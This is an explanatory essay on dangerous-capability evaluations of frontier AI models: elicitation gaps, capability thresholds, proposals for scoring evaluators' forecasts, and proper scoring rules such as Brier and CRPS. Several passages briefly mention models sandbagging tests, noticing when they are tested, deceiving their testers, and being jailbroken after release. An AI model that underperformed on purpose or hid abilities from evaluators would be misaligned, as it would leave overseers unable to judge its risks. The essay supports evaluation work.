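# Scoring AI evaluators on forecasts of future capabilities

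## Why an evaluator's safety verdict is seldom proved right or wrong

Before they release a powerful new AI model, developers usually test it for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and the people or organisations that run them are called evaluators. Some evaluators work inside the developer. Others are outsiders, such as METR, which specialises in assessing AI risk, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. Outsiders sometimes get deep access, as in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning.

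Companies decide what to release, and under what restrictions, partly based on evaluators' conclusions, but people rarely find out afterwards whether a given conclusion was correct. One proposed remedy is to have evaluators also forecast things that will be known within months, and to score those forecasts.

### From a test to a verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model until the risk has been dealt with. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

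Much depends on the third step, elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability on a task. A model may refuse a dangerous request, or fail at a long job because it has no way to run code or keep notes. So evaluators refine the prompt, supply tools, build software around the model that lets it plan and retry (scaffolding), or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model did in a test and how well the same model can do with better elicitation.

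The verdict refers to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. Anthropic's policy, which dates from 2023, follows the same pattern, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments.

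Test scores alone do not determine the verdict. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level in question. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal group of company leaders. If the scores stayed under the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below that level. It may also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. The group decides by what OpenAI calls holistic judgement, which includes judging how good the tests were.

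OpenAI's assessments in the summer of 2026 show the range of possible verdicts. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed that family of models below Critical in cybersecurity. The two stronger models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had linked them into working attacks.

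### What a failed test leaves open

When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can, but when it fails, the evaluator knows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Its best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Anyone who had judged the model weak at this task from the first result would have been wrong, and could not have known it from that result.

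Later work has produced more measurements of the gap. AISI varied only the budget of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The model solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber exercises only with budgets of ten million tokens or more, and some took up to fifty million. On public software-engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by roughly 25%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a METR finding that on certain tasks elicitation made far more difference than moving from one model version to another. If *Frontier Lag* reports this correctly, the uncertainty around a "below the threshold" verdict can be larger than the difference in capability between one model and the next.

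One problem is that most benchmarks measure average performance, while safety depends on the best a model can do under favourable conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may stall on a CAPTCHA or a server fault that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. A person can clear such obstacles by hand in a small study, but hardly across hundreds of tasks. The paper also notes that benchmark tasks tend to resemble the tasks on which developers can most easily train models, so a high score may overstate how well the model does on other tasks. A score is therefore a firm lower bound on ability only for the tasks in the test, and applying it to messier work requires a further inference.

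OpenAI accepts the main point and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the whole point of testing is to put an upper bound on capabilities. That seems fair, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to be able to say what the model cannot do.

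How much the missing ceiling matters depends on the danger. For human misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They may have a version without safety training, or permission to fine-tune, and if attackers have neither, the evaluators' failure after a determined effort is real evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart grant this in principle, though they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of it. Evaluators would also lose this advantage if someone stole the model's weights. For harm that a model might do on its own initiative, the relevant limit is whatever the model itself can do. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This concern has become harder to set aside as models get better at noticing tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the highlights of OpenAI's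 November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor. Noticing a test is far from cheating on it, but it makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

For some years evaluators could work around this problem when a model failed at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, because a modest elicitation gap then hardly mattered. That margin has been shrinking. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". METR hit a similar limit in March 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which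 the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Harder tests would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates the cost of adding fifty 32-hour tasks to METR's set. Two human attempts at each task, for comparison, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The post predicts that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

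Someone can refute a verdict of "below the threshold" by getting the same model to perform better later, but nobody can confirm it, because the next attempt might always succeed. Refuting it also requires somebody to keep working on a model after its successor has arrived. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the biological question, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

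A verdict of "above the threshold" is easier to check, at least as a statement about ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had planted no way in. Both Astra models solved it, which fits OpenAI's September judgement. But AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and it cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The test also doesn't show how much harm the models' abilities will lead to.

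### Why quiet years teach so little

People most want an answer to that second question, but the precautions taken around a worrying model interfere with the evidence. In the weeks before OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical, when it could not yet rule that out, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It trained Astra to refuse more (the model turned down 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol) and planned to open its most advanced cyber abilities at first only to a small group of testers. If no disaster follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or it may be that no attacker would have succeeded, or even tried, without them. The outcome is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic has also applied stricter safeguards as a precaution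 when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, which may well be prudent but removes the chance to learn what would have happened without them.

Even an actual incident may not settle whether a safety verdict was right. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working through a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. That may be true, but it is a claim about events that did not happen.

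Catastrophes are also rare or unprecedented, and the thresholds single out such dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk enters its most closely watched categories only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the outcome with the tools of around 2021, so evaluators have no historical frequency to consult. The risk must also be immediate or irremediable once it occurs, so evaluators would discover a mistake too late for the discovery to be of much use.

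Years without a disaster provide little evidence about which evaluator's risk estimate is more accurate. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and ten years pass without one. The first estimate implied about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.99 to the tenth power), and the second about 99%. An observer who trusted the two evaluators equally at the start should now favour the second by only roughly 52 to 48, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

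An evaluator who judges models safe may go a whole career without learning whether any of those verdicts was right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow learns the outcome within a day, and after a year has several hundred outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

### The proposal and its two claims

Since evaluators get no feedback on the important questions, the proposal is that they also state probabilities for things that will be known soon. These might include whether another team will get a markedly higher score out of the same model within three months, or whether the developer's next model will pass a named test by a given date. (The AI governance researcher Alan Chan has suggested one version, called prediction evaluations.) Once the outcomes were known, someone would grade the probabilities with a formula that rewards honest ones and keep the results as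 a public record. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators might earn some confidence in their predictions through a good track record, but that "currently these track records do not exist". They also doubted that there would be many generations of models in which to build one before models became dangerous.

The proposal contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that scoring makes evaluators better at forecasting questions whose answers become known, and shows which evaluators are best at them. With enough forecasts and honest grading, the scores can test this claim.

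The second claim is that the resulting ranking carries over to questions that never resolve, such as how likely a given model is to contribute to mass death if its developer releases it. This claim could be false even if the first is true. An evaluator might predict test scores very well, because scores tend to follow trends, and still have no particular insight into how many people would attempt an attack or how well the authorities would respond. Nobody can check the second claim by waiting for the answers, whose absence prompted the scheme. The evidence for it has to be indirect, either from other fields in which both short-range and long-range forecasts have resolved, or from the steps in a catastrophe estimate that do resolve.

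## What evaluators can be asked to forecast

The idea of grading people on their predictions about a model began as a way to check whether they understood it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) worried about models that try to deceive their testers. Catching such a model means outwitting a capable adversary, which might be harder than training an honest model. Hubinger therefore proposed evaluating the developer as well as the model, by checking whether the developer understands what sort of model it has and why the model turned out that way.

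One possible measure of understanding is how well developers can predict a model's behaviour in new situations. Hubinger listed this option and gave two reasons to doubt it. Skill at predicting behaviour on ordinary tasks might not carry over to the dangerous cases, which nobody can test directly. A developer could also predict well without understanding the model, for instance by training a similar one and watching what it does.

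These doubts were about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims are benign. Hubinger thought that behavioural tests would probably be enough for capabilities, and Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) repeats this view. It would be hard for a model to hide an ability while being fine-tuned to use it. Forecasting test scores is therefore a more modest use of prediction than the one Hubinger criticised, though the first doubt applies to it too.

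### Chan's procedure and Hobbhahn's range

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, turned the idea into a procedure. In the main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model:

1. The developer submits the model along with the results of its own initial tests.
2. The regulator builds a second, held-out set of tests. They cover the same category of task but with more varied inputs, and perhaps with different tools. If the initial tests dealt with some chemical weapons, the new ones might deal with others.
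3. The regulator puts the developer's forecasters in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests, and describes the tests to them in detail.
4. For each test, the forecasters answer yes or no: will the model succeed?
5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator, acting as judge, compares the results with the answers. If the developer runs them, someone has to make sure that it doesn't adjust the results to fit its predictions.

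Without the restriction in step 3, the developer could run the tests and report the results as predictions. Chan also considers limiting the forecasters' time, computing power or access to the model, but not so severely that nobody could predict the results even for a well-understood model. A developer that predicts badly might have to test more, monitor the model more closely after release, or delay the release.

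Chan suggests deciding what counts as doing badly by comparison with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it. Such a group is nearly essential. In Chan's example, accuracy near 50% indicates poor understanding, but if a model fails nine out of ten hard tests, anyone who always answers "no" will be 90% accurate. A control group can do that too, so the developer gets no credit for it. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish a forecaster who is 55% sure from one who is 99% sure, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities instead.

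Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, proposed basing decisions about a model on forecasts of its capabilities. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) had argued that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" to elicit a capability. In the discussion that followed, Hobbhahn gave up on strict guarantees about what a model will never do and suggested forecasting a range of capabilities. If the 95% upper bound of the range crossed an agreed level, the developer would treat the model differently. A team that had spent $1 million and ten person-years on elicitation would predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times that effort could achieve, allowing for better techniques in future.

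Later results can show that an evaluator's forecast ranges were wrong. If 95% of outcomes should fall below the upper bound, about 5% should land above it. If 25% do, the evaluator has been understating what models can do. Setting every bound far too high would avoid this, but it would also trigger any precautions tied to the bound every time.

### Types of question

In Chan's design, the evaluator forecasts how a model it has just examined will perform on held-out tests. The answers arrive within days, as soon as someone runs the tests, and good forecasts suggest that the evaluator knows which tasks the model fails. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets a similar task for computer programs. Each program receives a description of an AI system and the questions of a hidden benchmark, and estimates the probability that the system answers each question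 correctly. The organisers score the estimates the program makes before seeing any of the system's graded answers, and those it makes after seeing 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them.

A system's reputation can help a forecaster predict its accuracy. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked three language models to estimate various systems' accuracy in advance. Given two systems, the models picked the higher scorer 77 to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer one. In a separate comparison, Claude did almost as well from the system's name alone (81.7%) as from a full description (82.0%). Claude was much worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

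Evaluators who have spent weeks with a model should therefore forecast individual tasks, where reputation helps least. However, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models working from descriptions gave useful signals about which benchmarks were harder, though they struggled to predict exact scores. Reputation also helps less with new material. Shan and colleagues found no clear advantage over release dates on benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended.

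Forecasts about further elicitation bear more directly on a "below the threshold" verdict. The evaluator predicts what score another team will get from the same model with a stated budget. That team's score, usually available after weeks or months, gives the forecast a clear answer, which the verdict lacks. Anthropic has used forecasts of this kind for Claude 3 Opus. A poor record on these forecasts would mean that the evaluator misjudges how much capability its own tests miss.

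The elicitation budget is hard to state. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the effort that a motivated attacker would make, but concedes that elicitation has no clear stopping point. The amount of effort can greatly affect the result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with three tools and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model got 62.2%. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

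An evaluator can also forecast how the developer's next model will score. The answer comes with the next round of tests, typically months later, and depends on the pace of progress as well as on the current model. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of making such forecasts. The one they chose fits a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which summarises users' preferences between pairs of models, and then an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score:

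$$\text{Elo} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data. On past frontier models, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot reliably forecast future models' capabilities. A forecast that is off by nine or ten points is still informative about a benchmark, but it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Since a simple curve does this well, an evaluator has to beat the curve to show special insight.

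Evaluators can also be asked when a model will cross a capability threshold. The answer usually comes from the developer's announcement, which can take weeks or years. On August 7, 2026, for example, an evaluator could have given a probability that OpenAI would judge Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity by the end of September, and would have had the answer by September 1. Such a forecast tests how well the evaluator understands the company as well as the model, because company leaders make the decision and can change the thresholds. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked whether OpenAI would report a model at "Medium" or higher on cybersecurity by the end of 2025. OpenAI revised its framework that year, and the new version has no Medium threshold, so anyone writing such a question needs to say how it will be scored if the category is removed.

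Forecasts of what users will discover after release come closest to real conditions. Apollo Research noted in 2024 that users had jailbroken almost every recent model, or got around its refusals, within hours or days of release. Everyone would therefore predict that a new model will be jailbroken, so the question needs to be more specific. For example, evaluators could forecast whether anyone will publish, within 60 days, a method that gets the model to comply with half of a fixed list of forbidden requests. The result would show whether the evaluator's own attempts were a good guide to what thousands of outsiders can do. But successful attackers may keep quiet, and some discoveries take much longer. Chan gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Researchers discovered its benefits only after GPT-3's release.

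### A complete question

Forecasters can answer with a probability or a range, and the question needs exact terms in either case. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) uses both formats. About half of its roughly 30 questions ask for the probability of an event, and the rest ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from AI Futures Project, covers benchmark scores and revenues.

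Suppose that an evaluator has tested a model, M, on 100 private cyber tasks and that M solved 22. The developer treats 40 as a sign that M may have reached its threshold. A question about further elicitation might then read as follows (the figures are invented):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | After further elicitation by Team B, will M solve at least 40 of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 of the suite? |
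| Model | The same version of M that the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards switched off. |
| Elicitation budget | Three engineers for six weeks, and $200,000 of computing at list prices. Team B may change the prompts, tools and scaffolding and may fine-tune M, but not on the suite's tasks. It must use at least 80% of the computing budget. |
| Final test | One attempt at each task, with at most 10 million tokens per attempt. Only this run counts. |
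| Dates | Forecasters submit probabilities by January 15, 2027, before Team B starts. Team B completes the final test by March 15. |
| Resolver | Organisation C, which did not build or test M and makes no forecasts about it. It publishes the answer by March 31. |
| Fallback | If C finds broken tasks, it removes them and requires M to solve 40% of the rest. C cancels the question if fewer than 80 tasks remain, if M saw the tasks in training, or if Team B does not keep to the budget or the dates. |

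The evaluator might answer 15%, and give a second probability for twice the budget. The limit of one attempt matters because repeated attempts can raise a score considerably, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in the Naptime project. Some benchmarks already specify test conditions this precisely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of very hard mathematics problems, allows a model one million tokens per problem and forces it to submit an answer after it has used 660,000.

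### When the benchmark fails first

Even a carefully worded question can end up without a clear answer if the benchmark is flawed. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a record of 80.9%, about six points below the forecast. But OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and had found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that were not in it.

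That comes to about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%, so the forecast of 87% may have been out of reach for any model that solved the problems fairly. Models could also score too high, because solutions had leaked into their training data. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It is therefore unclear how much of the six-point miss was due to the forecast and how much to the benchmark. OpenAI also stopped reporting the score, so a question that relied on its future reports would have lost its source.

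Switching to SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, would not have helped for long. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while software engineers found 249. A fallback rule for removing broken tasks should therefore specify who decides which ones are broken.

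Benchmark owners sometimes correct a test while a forecasting question about it is still open. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. A question that referred only to "the top score on Tier 4" would have changed meaning that day. When someone raised the possibility of a revision on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, its creator improvised a plan to ask Epoch for scores on the original version and, failing that, to make a best guess from public information. Scores can also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI's own results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more compute or a different subset of problems.

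Another problem is saturation, where models become too good for a test to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternative statistical models lowered recent AI models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. A reduction of that size would lower an estimate of 30 hours to 19.5 and reverse the answer to "Will the time horizon exceed 24 hours?" Such a question has to specify the tasks and the method of analysis in advance.

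Cancelling a question whenever its benchmark saturates can distort the record. Benchmarks saturate when models improve quickly, so cancellation would erase the mistakes of forecasters who expected slow progress. Where possible, the fallback should count a score at the test's ceiling as a "yes" for any threshold below the ceiling, and question writers should avoid thresholds above it.

### Why not just run more tests?

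Chan raises an objection to the whole exercise. A developer that is unsure how far its results generalise could instead run a wider range of tests. If the model also looks safe on those, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising.

This objection is strong for cheap tests of an existing model. Shan and colleagues found that a language model's advance estimate of a system's accuracy was about as informative as four graded answers (90% interval: zero to ten) on one collection of benchmarks and eight on another. In their simulations, starting from the estimate gave almost no advantage after seven answers. An experienced evaluator might do better than a language model, but when a graded answer costs little, it makes more sense to collect another fifty than to debate what the results will be.

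The objection is weaker when the tests are slow or impossible to run before the decision. Nobody can test a successor that does not exist yet, or use an elicitation technique that nobody has invented. Forecasts also provide information about the evaluator, which more tests of the model do not, and the evaluator's judgement has to cover whatever the tests leave out.

Evaluators also don't have to choose between forecasting and testing, since someone must run the tests anyway to score the forecasts. Chan suggests that teams already running evaluations start by making predictions internally, which would take little extra time because they would only need to write the predictions down before seeing the results. Chan recognises that everyone might predict about equally well, or equally badly. The forecasts would then be much less useful for deciding which evaluators to trust.

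## How a probability forecast is scored

An evaluator who gives a 30% chance to something that then happens hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since such events happen fairly often. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and the average over many forecasts measures how good they were. Much of the theory comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would get a good grade than to predict the weather, and proposed a score that would give them no reason to tailor their forecasts to the grade.

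For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

Suppose that an evaluator forecasts whether a developer's next model will cross three capability thresholds, and answers 30% for cybersecurity, 30% for biology and 5% for automated AI research. The model crosses only the cybersecurity threshold. The scores are $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$, $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$ and $(0.05-0)^2 = 0.0025$, with a mean of 0.194. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster would get 0, someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25, and someone who was always certain and always wrong would get 1. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

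### Why honesty pays

Suppose that the evaluator believes the chance of a crossing is $q$ but states $p$. The penalty will be $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-q$, so the evaluator expects

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so stating anything other than $q$ raises the expected penalty. An evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for honestly answering 30%, 0.25 for answering 10% or 50%, and 0.30 for answering 0%.

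*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. The proof assumes that the evaluator cares only about the expected score and that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy stated the second assumption explicitly in his 1956 work on scoring rules. That assumption can fail when a developer reacts to a forecast.

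Squaring the error may look like a needless complication, but the plain distance $|p-y|$, or absolute error, is not proper. Under it, the evaluator expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q).$$

If the evaluator's believed probability $q$ is below one half, the expected absolute error shrinks as the forecast $p$ falls, so the best answer is 0%. An evaluator with a belief of 30% expects an error of 0.42 from answering honestly and 0.30 from answering 0%. In the example, the evaluator's three forecasts have a mean absolute error of 0.35. A colleague who answered 0% every time would have scored better, at 0.33, despite ruling out a crossing that happened. The Brier score correctly ranks the evaluator ahead of the colleague, at 0.194 against 0.333.

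*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that absolute error rewards people for stating the median. When an event has a 30% chance, the median outcome is "no". Many dangerous events are less likely than not, so scoring by absolute error would reward evaluators for calling them impossible.

### The logarithmic score

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace at least to the statistician I. J. Good's work in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the example, the penalties are $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$, $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ and $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$, with a mean of 0.54. This score is also strictly proper, because the expected penalty, $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, has slope $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it.

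The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over small probabilities. Suppose one evaluator answers 0.1% when the true chance is 5%, and another answers 45.1% when it is 50%. Both are off by 4.9 percentage points, and on average both score about 0.0024 worse on the Brier score than if they had given the true chance. On the logarithmic score, the first evaluator scores 0.148 worse on average and the second only 0.005 worse. For catastrophic risks, the logarithmic score seems closer to what people care about, because a 1 in 20 risk warrants very different precautions from a 1 in 1,000 risk.

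The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to an evaluator who answers 0% to something that then happens, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. The organisers could forbid answers below 1%, but they would then be unable to tell a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. Publishing both scores takes little extra work, and if they disagreed, the cause would usually be a few very confident forecasts that are worth checking.

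Infinitely many other scores are strictly proper. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a recipe for them in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous. The recipe starts with any curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1 that bends downwards throughout, as $q(1-q)$ does. For a forecast $p$, it uses the straight line that touches the curve at $p$. The line's height at 0 is the penalty if the event does not happen, and its height at 1 is the penalty if it does. For an evaluator who believes $q$, the expected penalty is the line's height at $q$. That height is above the curve unless $p = q$, so evaluators minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, whichever curve the organisers choose. The choice of curve affects how large the penalty is for each kind of mistake.

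### Forecasts of a number

An evaluator may also forecast a benchmark result directly. For model M, which solved 22 of 100 cyber tasks, the evaluator could give a probability for each result that further elicitation might produce, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would grade the whole distribution. If $F(z)$ is the stated probability that the result will be $z$ or lower, and $y$ is the actual result, then

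$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be at most $z$?" over every cut-off $z$. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected Brier score at each cut-off, so it also gives the best expected total.

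For a bell-shaped (normal) forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. Writing $u = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the penalty is

$$\sigma\left[u\,(2\Phi(u)-1) + 2\varphi(u) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

The table shows the penalties for four forecasts centred on 30 tasks:

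| Forecast | Penalty if the result is 30 | Penalty if the result is 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 30, standard deviation 2 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 30, standard deviation 8 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 30, standard deviation 16 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the penalty in number of tasks, and for a single-number forecast it equals the distance between the forecast and the result. A narrow forecast receives almost no penalty when it is right and a large one when it is wrong, so evaluators do best when they state as much doubt as they have.

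The logarithmic score can also score forecasts of numerical quantities, but it gives no credit for probability placed near the actual value. And if forecasters submit smooth probability curves for a quantity that can take only certain values, they can earn unreasonably high scores by putting tall, narrow spikes on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scores on a benchmark with 100 tasks can only be whole numbers, so a scheme for scoring evaluators would have the same loophole unless it asked for a probability for each possible result.

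Hobbhahn's proposal requires only a 95% upper bound. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard penalty for such a bound, which is 0.95 for each task by which the result exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each task by which it falls short. If the result is 42 tasks, the penalty is 0.15 for a bound of 45, 4.75 for a bound of 37, and 2.90 for a bound of 100. An evaluator therefore can't get a good score by setting every bound far too high.

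### Calibration, resolution and luck of the draw

A mean Brier score mixes together several things that a reader would like to know separately. Suppose that an evaluator uses a few distinct probabilities, stating $p_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ occasions, and that the event happened on a fraction $f_k$ of those occasions and on a fraction $f$ of all occasions. Then the mean Brier score equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-f_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-f)^2 \;+\; f(1-f).$$

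The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, which measures how well the evaluator's different answers separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. The term $f(1-f)$ is inherent uncertainty, which depends on the questions and not on the evaluator.

In the example, one of the two events forecast at 30% happened, and the one forecast at 5% did not. Miscalibration is 0.028, resolution is 0.056 and inherent uncertainty is 0.222, so the score is $0.028-0.056+0.222=0.194$. The miscalibration figure means very little, because with only two forecasts of 30%, the observed frequency could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, makes the broader objection that calibration describes the long run and is therefore unsuitable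 for comparing forecasters in the present.

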